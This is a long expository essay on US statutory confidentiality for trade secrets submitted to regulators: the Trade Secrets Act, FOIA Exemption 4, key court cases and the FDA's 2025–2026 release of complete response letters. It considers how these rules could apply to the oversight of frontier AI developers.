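# Statutory confidentiality for trade secrets submitted to regulators, and its use for AI oversight

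## Three ways to show a company's secrets to an outsider

Statutory confidentiality protects the information a company gives to a government agency by making it illegal for the agency's officials to reveal it without authority. American drug and chemical regulation depends on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot judge a new medicine without knowing what is in the tablet, how the factory makes it and what happened to the people who took it in trials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is in much the same position with an industrial chemical. Both agencies need information that competitors would pay for. A regulator of artificial intelligence would have the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one, because information makes up so much of the property of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US government has started to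 take an interest in such models, most visibly in an executive order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models, which Edwards (2026) described in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*.

Sometimes the safety problem and the company's secret are the same fact. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, describes how the Winthrop Chemical Company's best-selling antibiotic, sulfathiazole, was found in 1941 to have deadly contamination. FDA inspectors traced it to the way Winthrop made the tablets. The tableting machines for two different drugs stood next to each other in one room, where workers could easily mix the drugs up. Winthrop kept its manufacturing methods from competitors. It also falsely told the FDA that only one lot was bad, and told its customers that the tablets had a less serious fault. The FDA published the details in a press release, including those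 about the machines. Morten points out that publishing in such a case may anger the company, weaken incentives across the industry and land the agency in court, but keeping quiet may leave people to take a dangerous product.

### What counts as a secret

The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for federal juries, defines a trade secret as information that other people do not generally know and cannot readily find out by proper means, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, and that draws economic value from being secret. A drug's formula can meet that test, and so can the exact percentages of the components in a chemical mixture. *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*, by Hathaway, Rawson and colleagues, lists those percentages among the things the EPA may collect and companies regard as secret. For AI, the obvious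 example is a model's weights. These are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can use them to run it.

Officials who handle requests for government records use a narrower definition. The Department of Justice's guide to those requests limits trade secrets to valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a company uses to make goods, and requires the secret to relate directly to the production process. The FDA's regulations use nearly the same wording. This definition covers a manufacturing method but not a plan to enter a new market, even if competitors would value the plan.

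Confidential business information is a wider category that covers trade secrets and other non-public commercial or financial information that a regulator holds. The FDA calls the part that falls outside its definition of a trade secret "confidential commercial information," meaning valuable data that a business uses and would customarily hold in strict confidence. A drug company's planned launch date would ordinarily qualify, as would a chemical maker's customer list or an AI developer's budget for computing power. According to the Department of Justice's guide, the great majority of court disputes over submitted business information concern the wider category and not trade secrets proper.

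Even the general definition of a trade secret covers a lot at an AI company. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) lists several possible trade secrets, including a model's architecture, its training data, its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) and knowledge of which research ideas failed. The fact that a developer is pursuing some capability might also qualify. Hattingh also describes a harder case, in which a developer invents an efficient new safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from the basic idea alone. The developer could then justifiably withhold the whole procedure, and outsiders could not judge whether the test was any good.

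Companies also keep secrets that have no commercial value in this sense. Morten's examples include evidence of improper payments to officials and of safety law violations. Neither definition is meant to protect such evidence, but an outsider can't tell a redacted formula from a redacted violation, so somebody has to be able to read the redacted text. When Hattingh examined AI transparency bills from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois in September 2025, the drafts let developers remove whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets and contained no procedure for verifying or contesting the removals.

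### Why a rival could ask for the file

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption or exclusion applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023), "anyone" includes corporations, and an agency's records include documents it obtained from others, provided it controls them when the request arrives. If FOIA had no exemptions, a competitor could request the manufacturing process a drug maker had filed with the FDA, and the FDA would have to send it.

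Businesses use FOIA to study each other. Kwoka (2016), in *Inside FOIA, Inc*, went through agencies' request logs for 2013 and found that commercial requesters accounted for 79 percent of requests at the EPA and between three-quarters and 85 percent at the FDA (the article gives both figures). Some wanted information about competitors, while others were preparing lawsuits, checking a company before a deal, or reselling the records. Law Street Media's *Public Right, Private Privilege* reports a later count, for a single month, in which commercial organizations were still the FDA's largest group of requesters, with 473 requests against 118 from the news media. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in total in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2026).

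A requester can learn something just from being told whether a file exists. The chief FOIA officer at the Securities and Exchange Commission told Kwoka that firms vetting a company often learn as much from hearing that there is no investigative file as from receiving one. An AI regulator that confirmed it held a file on an unannounced model would reveal that the model existed.

Of FOIA's nine exemptions, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Department of Justice explains in its training slides that the exemption encourages companies to supply accurate and reliable information and protects them from a competitive disadvantage for doing so. But the Congressional Research Service notes that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records without requiring them to. A company relying only on Exemption 4 would therefore depend on the agency's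 discretion. Stronger protection comes from laws that bind the officials themselves, chiefly the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a federal crime for them to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes it.

### Classification, statute and contract

A government has three main ways to let outsiders examine a company's secrets without making them public. Classification is government secrecy for national security, and it limits access to people who hold a clearance and need the information. Statutory confidentiality protects what companies submit to a regulator. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone given access to information promises not to reveal it.

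| | Classification | Statutory confidentiality | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the duty? | The President, by executive order | The legislature, by a law that binds officials | The company and the recipient, by agreement |
| Who may see the information? | People with a clearance, a signed NDA and a need to know | Agency staff, and others whom the law admits | Whoever the company agrees to show it to |
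| Who checks that secrecy is deserved? | Government officials, with an appeals panel | The agency, and a court if someone sues | Nobody, unless a dispute reaches court |
| What happens to someone who leaks? | Loss of access or job; prosecution under other laws in some cases | A fine, up to a year in prison, loss of office | A lawsuit for breach of contract |
| Can the company refuse access? | Yes, unless some other law compels it | Usually not, where the regulator has power to demand the information | Yes |

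Presidents have run the classification system through executive orders since at least 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed, restricts the power to classify to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials who have been given that power. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could cause, so commercial loss to a company is not enough. Officials may not classify anything to restrain competition, hide a violation of law or save someone from embarrassment. People with authorized access may challenge a classification they think improper and take the challenge to an interagency panel. An official who knowingly or negligently breaches the order by classifying something faces the same range of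 sanctions as one who leaks, from a reprimand to dismissal.

The order is of limited use for AI because it covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Test results that a federal agency obtained, showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, might well qualify. A training method on a developer's own servers generally would not, and classification gives officials no power to obtain it. Classifying a government report on a dangerous flaw in a model would also keep it from the engineers best placed to fix the flaw, unless they held clearances. The order allows disclosure to people without clearances only in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life.

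An NDA is simpler. An AI developer can let a testing group examine an unreleased model as soon as both have signed, and FOIA does not apply to a private group's files because the group is not a federal agency. (An agency that signed an NDA would still need a FOIA exemption to withhold the agency records it held.) The weakness is that the company decides who can examine what, and for how long, and can refuse altogether. It can also write the agreement broadly enough to cover findings unrelated to competition. Morten cites work by the legal scholars Charles Tait Graves and Sonia Katyal, who found companies and agencies using confidentiality agreements and trade secrecy claims to block inquiries by journalists, researchers and employees who want to report wrongdoing.

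A contract also does little to deter someone without money, and damages cannot make a published secret secret again. Even the government uses contracts as a supplement when protecting classified information. Everyone who gets access signs an NDA, which makes it easier to bring a civil or administrative action against them if they leak, according to a government booklet for signers reposted by The Black Vault, an online archive of official documents.

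Under statutory confidentiality, an official's duty to protect a company's secrets comes with the job, so the company does not negotiate it. The duty still applies when the information is shared, so other government employees who receive exempt records from the FDA come under the same restrictions as its own staff. Officials do not need a security clearance just because a file contains a trade secret. How closely agencies check a claim of secrecy varies a good deal. A company that sends the EPA chemical data must usually supply substantiation, meaning written reasons for the claim, with specific facts. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns that "bare assertions" of competitive harm are not enough. At the FDA, the question tends to come up later, when somebody requests the record and the agency asks the company whether it objects.

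This arrangement is useful to a regulator because it usually comes with a power to demand information. Morten calls the information-gathering powers of federal regulators "sweeping and durable", but also observes that trade secrecy claims now hinder some regulators from getting information in the first place. Confidentiality and the power to demand information are separate provisions, and a confidentiality law alone would leave an AI agency relying on companies to volunteer information, much as an NDA does.

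Supporters of a confidentiality statute for AI regulators can therefore present it as a middle course, firmer than a contract and open to more people than classification. That is roughly right about who may see the information and what happens to a leaker. It is less accurate about what happens when a company refuses to share information, because a regulator with the power to demand it is in a stronger position than under either alternative. The case for using such a law in AI oversight also depends on whether officials at agencies that already have one keep secrets, how often companies mark as confidential what they have no right to hide, and whether patients or workers have been harmed because a regulator kept information confidential. It may be hardest to establish whether companies tell a regulator more when the law protects what they say.

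## The Trade Secrets Act: what it forbids and how it is enforced

The Trade Secrets Act grew out of a Civil War tax law. In 1864 Congress barred revenue officers from revealing certain business information without authority. Tax agents at the time could enter any home or business to look for taxable property, and they held most of the confidential financial information, rather than officials in Washington. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this history and concluded that legislators had worried mainly about "feckless or corrupt revenue agents". In 1948 Congress merged the tax provision with two others, for the Tariff Commission and the Department of Commerce, to form 18 U.S.C. 1905, which applies across the federal government.

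### Who can commit the crime

Section 1905 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to any officer or employee of the United States or of a federal agency. Congress later added people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain agents of the Justice Department in antitrust investigations, and private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one exchange program.

The Act does not cover many of the people who might handle a company's secrets. It leaves out laboratories that test products for an agency under contract. It also leaves out state officials and foreign regulators, even if a federal agency gave them the file. These people may have duties under a contract, their own state's or country's law, or another federal statute. For example, the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, has a separate penalty. But a company that wants them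 bound has to look for each of those duties separately.

Congress could have written section 1905 more broadly, as it did the ban on leaking crop reports in the same chapter. That ban covers anyone "acting for or on behalf of the United States", which would seem to include contractors, and carries up to ten years in prison, against one year under section 1905.

Section 1905 covers former officials less clearly than current ones. It applies to a private-sector employee who "is or was assigned" to an agency, but for federal staff the wording is only "being an officer or employee". An official who disclosed a trade secret after resigning could argue that the section no longer applied. This would matter to an AI regulator, since its engineers could easily leave for a frontier developer.

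The person who receives the secret commits no offense under section 1905. An older version of the tax provision made it a crime for anyone to print details from an income return, but the 1948 revisers left that part out because the tax code already covered it.

### What officials may not reveal

The official must have obtained the information through the job, whether in the ordinary course of work, during an inspection or from a report that a company filed. The information must also concern trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, somebody's identity, confidential statistical data, or the amount or source of income, profits, losses or expenditures.

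The Trade Secrets Act covers much more than trade secrets, however one defines them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, thought it covered "practically any commercial or financial data collected by any federal employee", in a passage quoted in *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act. Even the way an AI developer organizes its safety testing is arguably part of its "operations", which the Trade Secrets Act also covers.

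Almost any form of disclosure can violate the Trade Secrets Act. The official may not publish, divulge, disclose or make the information known "in any manner or to any extent", so a remark to a friend at a rival company can violate the Act just as a press release can. The prosecution need not prove that the official gained anything or that the company lost money.

Section 1905 does not expressly require intent, unlike the crop-report provision, which requires a willful leak. But prosecutors must still prove knowledge. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, the Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors, they must show that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that it was confidential in the sense that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. The knowledge requirement comes from *United States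 v. Wallington*, a 1989 appeals court decision, and protects an official who honestly mistakes a confidential file for a public one.

The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender "shall be removed from office or employment". For a career official, losing the job may well be the most serious of these. The fine could not exceed $1,000 until 1996, when Congress replaced that cap with a reference to the general rules on federal fines.

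### When the law authorizes disclosure

An official commits no crime if the law authorizes the disclosure. *Chrysler* is still the leading decision on what counts as authorization. Chrysler sold to the government, so it had to file reports on its workforce and affirmative action programs. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told the company that third parties had asked for documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release the documents, and the company sued on the day they were due to be released.

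Chrysler first argued that Exemption 4 required the agency to withhold the documents. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and confirmed that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require it. The justices found support in FOIA's provision on remedies, which lets a court order the release of a record but not block it.

The Court rejected the government's argument that section 1905 was an anti-leak law that did not apply to releases approved by the head of an agency. That reading would have protected a company from disclosure by a disloyal clerk but not by the agency itself. Under the Court's ruling, an agency head needs legal authority to disclose information, just as a clerk does.

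A regulation can supply the authority only if it is a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights and obligations. It must also rest on a power that Congress granted, and a court must be able to conclude that Congress contemplated rules of that kind when it granted the power, though Congress need not have spelled them out. Finally, the agency must have followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a proposal and letting the public comment.

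The government relied on disclosure regulations that the Labor Department had issued for its program against job discrimination by contractors. The Court found that Congress had not adequately authorized these regulations, because it had not been concerned with releasing business secrets when it passed the laws that arguably supported the program. The department had also issued the regulations without notice and comment. Neither the "housekeeping statute", which lets department heads manage their own records, nor FOIA, which does not apply to exempt material, authorized disclosure.

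The Court refused to assume that a power to collect information includes a power to publish it. So if Congress let an AI agency demand test results but said nothing about publishing them, the agency's officials would probably have no authority to release the confidential ones, even if the results were alarming.

### How a company stops a release

The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected Chrysler's claim that it could sue under section 1905 itself, because the section is a criminal statute and it saw no sign that Congress meant companies to enforce it. But Chrysler could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Under that Act a court sets aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", which includes a disclosure that violates section 1905. The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether these documents fell within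 the section.

According to the Federalist Society, when somebody requests a company's information under FOIA, the agency must first tell the company and ask for its views. If the agency decides to release the record over the company's objection, the company may sue to block the release. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit because the plaintiff wants the agency to keep a record secret.

According to the Department of Justice, the company bears the burden of justifying secrecy in court. The judge ordinarily decides only whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, based on the record the agency compiled before the lawsuit. A company that sent the agency a short, vague objection may therefore have little to support its case. If the requester withdraws the request, the case ends.

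Timing also limits the remedy. A court will not usually intervene before the agency makes a final decision to release, and a federal district court held in 1992 that a company has no plausible reverse-FOIA claim once the record is out. The suit therefore works against an official release that the company learns about in advance, but after a leak the company depends on a prosecutor to pursue the case.

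### How the crime became tied to Exemption 4

Section 1905 is so broad that, read literally, officials could release almost no business records without committing a crime, and FOIA would be nearly useless for such records. In *Chrysler*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say exactly how the section and Exemption 4 overlapped, but suggested in a footnote that any difference would have "limited practical significance" because the wording was so similar. The Department of Justice's *Business Confidentiality After Chrysler* (1980) criticized the decision for leaving several crucial issues undecided.

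By the mid-1980s most courts agreed on how Exemption 4 relates to section 1905, and the Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explained their approach to agencies. An official handling a request first asks whether Exemption 4 covers the record. If no exemption applies, FOIA requires release, and that requirement provides the authorization that section 1905 demands. If Exemption 4 applies, FOIA does not authorize release, so the official needs other authority, such as a regulation that meets the conditions in *Chrysler*.

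The D.C. Circuit confirmed the link in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987). CNA, a government contractor, was trying to stop the Labor Department from releasing the company's equal employment reports. According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1987), the court held that the Trade Secrets Act is "at least coextensive" with Exemption 4, so the Act's criminal prohibition covers anything the exemption covers. CNA still lost, because the court agreed with the Labor Department that FOIA required it to disclose the reports.

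The court also refused to treat the Trade Secrets Act as a ground for withholding under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute specifically protects. If it had, an agency could have withheld nearly any fact about a business without satisfying Exemption 4.

In practice, agencies have much less discretion to release information than FOIA alone would give them, because section 1905 usually obliges them to withhold what Exemption 4 covers. The overlap may not be complete. In a 1984 opinion that the Department of Justice quotes, the Seventh Circuit remarked that information outside Exemption 4 is "even more clearly" outside section 1905. This suggests that the crime may be somewhat narrower than the exemption, in which case agencies could choose to release some exempt information. The department was unsure whether section 1905 should apply where withholding would protect only the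 government's interests, such as its ability to obtain similar information in future.

### One set of grocery figures, two tests

Because of this link, a court that redefines "confidential" in Exemption 4 also changes what officials can safely release. The Supreme Court redefined the term in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). For more than forty years, courts had followed *National Parks*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision. Under its main test, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position.

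In this dispute, the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the US Department of Agriculture for data on the food stamps that individual grocery stores redeemed (Department of Justice, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). The figures would show roughly how much business each store did with customers on the program.

The newspaper won under the old test. After a two-day trial, the district court ordered the department to release the figures, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains that the court was not persuaded that any competitive harm would be "substantial". The department did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, appealed instead and lost at the Eighth Circuit. At that stage the figures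 were outside Exemption 4, so FOIA required their release, and an official who sent them to the newspaper would have committed no crime.

The Supreme Court instead asked whether the grocers customarily and actually kept the figures private, and whether they had given them to the government under an assurance of privacy. Both were true, so the figures were confidential, and the grocers did not have to prove any harm. If *CNA* is right about the overlap, section 1905 now forbids an official to disclose the same figures unless some other law authorizes it, even though neither the data nor the likely effect on the stores has changed.

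Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of six, relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential". Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Confidential Commercial Information Exempt from FOIA* reports that he faulted the *National Parks* court for consulting the legislative history before the text. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would have kept a milder harm requirement. The Hill quotes him as saying that release "must also cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests." The grocers might have met that standard, since Breyer did not require the harm to be substantial.

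The difference would be larger for safety information. Suppose an AI developer gave an agency test results showing that users could easily get around a model's safeguards. Under *National Parks*, withholding the results would have required an explanation of how a competitor could exploit them, and embarrassment would not have been enough. The developer can now point out, under *Argus Leader*, that it never publishes such results.

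The Supreme Court left open whether a company needs an assurance of privacy from the government. The Justice Department later gave agencies an answer that favors companies. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, information that a company keeps private is confidential unless something indicated, expressly or by implication, that the government would publish it. An agency that expects to publish some of what it collects should therefore say so before the company submits it.

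The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 may partly preserve a requirement of harm. Castellano (2022) names it as one of the main causes of recent change in this area. Under that Act, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. A requester can therefore ask what harm the agency foresees. The agency can reply that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure anyway, and the dispute then depends again on section 1905.

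### A crime that prosecutors rarely charge

The Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to use section 1905 against officials who release information in a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA. It cites the "confusion" that followed *Chrysler* about which releases were proper. The policy does not rule out charges under other laws, such as the statute on theft of government property, and it does not relax employees' duty of confidentiality. The department's companion policy, *Protection of Government Property*, however, steers some cases away from the theft statute and towards alternatives that include section 1905.

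Prosecutions seem to be very rare. The page *Disclosure of confidential information generally* from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that compiles federal enforcement data, shows two under section 1905 across all agencies in fiscal year 2026. The figure may not cover the whole year, and one year of data can't establish a trend. It also doesn't show whether either case involved a company's secrets, since the section also protects information about individuals.

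Prosecutions may be rare because the Act deters leaks, since officials know they could lose their jobs and possibly go to prison. They may also be rare because agencies fail to catch leakers or deal with them quietly, or because leakers are charged under other statutes. A record of leaks would be better evidence of whether the Act deters leaks than the number of prosecutions is.

The other view is that the criminal prohibition mainly makes officials withhold too much. Morten argues that fear of trade secrecy law seriously hinders regulators from informing the public, and that much of this fear comes from misreading the law. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, wrote in 2020 that federal laws "generally prohibit" agencies from disclosing trade secrets, and several legal scholars have written much the same. Morten replies that their own statutes let most major regulators,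 including the FDA and EPA, disclose at least some of the trade secrets they hold. The Federal Trade Commission is the most notable exception.

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) make the argument in detail about the FDA's data on drug safety and effectiveness. They accept that *Chrysler* weakened an earlier case for disclosure but maintain that the FDA can act under existing law.

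Agencies were relying on section 1905 long before the recent debate. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, 28 agencies cited it as authority for withholding information at a House hearing in 1965, the year before Congress passed FOIA. It was the restriction they cited most often. This shows that the section was a convenient ground for refusing to release information. It is weaker evidence that officials feared the section, since an agency that prefers secrecy for its own reasons would cite the same law.

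Morten is right that it is too simple to say the Act "prohibits" disclosure, because an agency with the right regulation in place could lawfully disclose trade secrets. But an agency without one is in no better position than the Labor Department was in *Chrysler*.

The fear of prison looks exaggerated, given the policy on good-faith releases and the two prosecutions in TRAC's count. Civil litigation is a more plausible cause of caution, because an agency that releases a contested record may have to defend a reverse-FOIA suit in which the company relies mainly on section 1905. Individual officials also risk, at least in theory, prosecution and dismissal under section 1905 if they release too much, while the section contains no penalty for withholding too much.

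The good-faith policy concerns releases under FOIA, where somebody has requested a record. An official who wants to warn the public about a danger without waiting for a request, as the FDA did about Winthrop's tablets in 1941, cannot rely on the policy and needs authority from another law.

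## Drugs: what the FDA keeps secret, and the fight over its rejection letters

An FDA reviewer who tells a friend how a company makes its tablets can break two criminal laws: section 1905, which covers every federal employee, and section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 331(j)), which covers secrets that companies submit under that Act. Under its own regulations, the FDA also keeps more than manufacturing secrets confidential, in some cases even the fact that a company has applied to sell a drug. Since September 2025, the agency has published rejection letters on and off, though these regulations seem to forbid publishing them.

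### Three layers of secrecy

Section 301(j) protects less information than section 1905. It covers only what the FDA learns "concerning any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection", as quoted in a review of these rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray. That would include a company's method for coating a tablet, but not the tablet's launch date.

In other respects section 301(j) goes further. It applies to "any person", so it can cover a contractor or former official whom section 1905 might not. It forbids people to use a secret for their own advantage as well as to reveal it. It has no general exception for disclosures that the law authorizes, although it allows officials to share secrets within the health department, with Congress, and with courts hearing cases under the Act. An ordinary violation carries up to a year in prison.

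The FDA regulation 21 CFR 20.61 defines trade secrets and confidential commercial information and bars the agency from disclosing either to the public. It also sets out how the FDA notifies companies before a FOIA release. If a company and the agency cannot agree, the company has a few days to ask a court to block the release, according to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026).

Drug applications also have their own regulation, 21 CFR 314.430, which dates from 1985. It bars the FDA from revealing even that an application exists until the agency sends an approval or tentative approval letter, unless someone has already publicly disclosed or acknowledged the application. A nearly identical regulation, 21 CFR 601.51, covers biologics, which are medicines made from living material, such as vaccines and cell therapies. Secrecy about an application's existence matters because competitors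 who learn of it can infer that the company has finished its main trials and may be within a year or so of selling the drug.

### One application, from filing to the archive

If a private company applies for approval of a new heart drug without announcing it, the FDA cannot confirm that it has the application or release any of the data in it. If the company then announces the filing, as companies with shareholders often do, the FDA may acknowledge the application, but the data remain confidential.

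*CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) describes the one exception at this stage. Once the application's existence is public, the Commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data if the public needs it to consider "a specific pending issue". The FDA uses this exception when it takes a drug to a public meeting of outside advisers.

Much of a drug's file becomes public once the FDA approves it. For certain new drugs, a statute requires the agency to publish the "action package", which contains the documents behind the decision. Study protocols, reports of adverse reactions, and correspondence between the company and the agency also become available, except for anything still confidential. The complete safety and effectiveness data are usually withheld until the FDA could lawfully approve a generic copy. Manufacturing methods,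 sales figures and the exact formula stay secret even then.

If the FDA turns the heart drug down, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why it will not approve the application in its present form. FDA regulations generally require the letter to describe every deficiency the reviewers found. The letter is not a final refusal. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. The FDA keeps the file confidential as long as the company might still seek approval.

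Under 314.430(f), the safety and effectiveness data in a failed application become available on request once nobody is working to get it approved, or once the FDA has issued a final refusal and the company has run out of appeals. The company can keep the data confidential by showing "extraordinary circumstances". If a company does nothing for a year after a complete response letter, the FDA may treat that as a request to withdraw the application.

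This rule depends on facts that outsiders seldom have. The company knows best whether work on a drug has stopped, and a researcher can hardly request the file on an application that the FDA has never admitted receiving. The rule is therefore least likely to lead to disclosure when a drug has failed, even though another company may need to know about a failed trial before it recruits patients for a similar one.

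### Outside advisers who become officials

The FDA often consults outside doctors and statisticians. It appoints them as special government employees rather than leaving them to sign NDAs with the drug company. Federal law defines a special government employee as someone who performs temporary duties for the government, paid or unpaid, on no more than 130 days in any 365.

A university cardiologist with such an appointment is an "employee of the United States" under section 1905, and faces the same fine, prison term and loss of office for unlawful disclosure as a career reviewer. FDA regulations let the agency show these advisers confidential material only for their FDA work, and place them under the same restrictions as its staff. Even an industry representative on an advisory panel may see trade secrets only after accepting such an appointment. The federal conflict-of-interest law also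 applies to these advisers, which matters in a field where many of the best experts also consult for a competitor.

In July 2026, for example, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts about deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for the heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. After a contentious meeting, the panel concluded that Capricor had not proved the treatment's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA can close any part of a meeting that would reveal trade secrets and continue with advisers who are under the duty of confidentiality.

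It is unclear whether section 1905 covers people who have left the government, which matters more for advisers than for career staff because advisers serve only briefly. Section 301(j) covers anyone, including former advisers, but protects only secret methods and processes. A former adviser who revealed a competitor's unpublished trial design might violate neither law. If an AI regulator similarly brought in academics to examine unreleased models, it would want a statute that expressly covered them after they returned to their universities.

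Advisers also cannot tell the public what they have read. Their access may improve the FDA's decision, but patients and investors learn only what the agency or the company chooses to publish. For a rejected drug, that was usually the company's press release.

### Rejection letters go public, 2025 to 2026

In 2010, before the present dispute, an FDA task force proposed releasing complete response letters when the agency issued them, including letters about drugs it had not approved. The task force would have left out letters about generic drugs, labeling changes and manufacturing changes. The manufacturing letters would have needed such heavy redaction that readers would learn little from them. Ropes & Gray notes that the task force thought the plan might require new regulations, and possibly legislation.

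The FDA did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who spoke in favor of publication before becoming Commissioner in 2017, decided against it in office. He later wrote that the obstacle was "never industry objections" but the staffing required to redact the letters. Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes the remark in *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader) and argues that the agency still has not solved the problem.

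On July 10, 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters as part of a drive for "radical transparency". The letters all concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that the great majority were already on the agency's website in other files. Publishing them was consistent with the agency's usual practice, since approval had opened those applications to disclosure.

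The real change came in September 2025. The FDA posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to post new ones promptly after sending them to companies. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details, but would leave in the companies' names. It gave several reasons: other developers could avoid common mistakes, patients and doctors would be better informed, and companies would have to give investors the whole story. (The FDA had complained in July that companies often misrepresented its reasons, citing a 2015 study by its own researchers.)

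The agency changed its policy without publishing a notice in the Federal Register or asking for public comment. Lawyers soon noticed the conflict with 314.430. Jungman (2025), in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, warned that the releases might "out" undisclosed applications. Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, said the policy could lead to litigation because it "strays so far from the regulations", according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*.

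On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition for a pharmaceutical company that it did not name. A citizen petition is a formal request that almost anyone may send to the FDA. The firm mainly asked the FDA to give companies the same notice and chance to object that they get when somebody requests a record under FOIA. But it also called the releases unlawful and asked the FDA to stop them immediately.

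The agency stopped posting new letters that month but did not formally confirm the pause until July. Makary had left by then. In April he had asked Congress to amend the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to expressly allow the FDA to release the contents of complete response letters. In early July the White House budget office posted notice of a forthcoming rule on "proactive disclosure". The text of the proposal was due in October, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026).

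The FDA ended the pause soon after confirming it, posting 14 letters on July 10, 2026, the oldest dated April 23. In the newest, the FDA rejected a cancer drug combination for the third time, and one of the developers, Hengrui Pharma, announced the rejection the same day, Fierce Biotech reported. The week before, the health department had said that the FDA was "evaluating the process and potential next steps".

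On November 12, the disclosures appeared to have stopped again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Any halt was short or incomplete. The FDA sent Summit Therapeutics a complete response letter for a lung cancer drug on November 13, and sent Capricor a second letter for deramiocel a week later. Both letters were on the FDA's website by December 2, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026). Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the letter itself.

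As of early December 2026, the FDA is publishing at least some letters about unapproved drugs. Two prominent cases are too few to show that it publishes all of them or has a settled policy on which to publish. It is still acting under the old regulation, because a rule that officials planned to propose only in October could hardly have gone through public comment and become final by December.

### Whose information is it?

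In a July 2025 newspaper article, Makary accepted that private commercial information belongs to the applicant but wrote that "the deliberations of agency scientists are not the property of the drug's sponsor." Under this legal argument, the FDA can remove the company's secrets from a letter and publish the rest, because it is the government's own reasoning.

This argument is stronger than the companies admit. Under 314.430, an "application" consists of what the company submits, but the FDA writes the complete response letter. A reviewer's opinion that a trial was too small to prove anything is not something the company developed, let alone a trade secret.

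But the regulation also lists correspondence between the FDA and the applicant among the records that become public after approval, which implies that it is confidential until then. The agency read the rule that way for decades. According to Skadden's *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* (2025), the FDA recognized that the letters contained substantial confidential information and did not publish them until it had approved the drug. A letter that criticizes a trial also has to describe it. And the ban on revealing that an application exists applies to any document, no matter who wrote it.

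The FDA also relies on Executive Order 14303, in which President Trump told agencies to release the data, analyses and conclusions behind scientific information that affects important decisions. The order does not help much, because it makes exceptions for disclosures that the law prohibits and for policies that protect confidential business information. Under *Chrysler*, the authority to release information that section 1905 protects also has to come from Congress, not the president.

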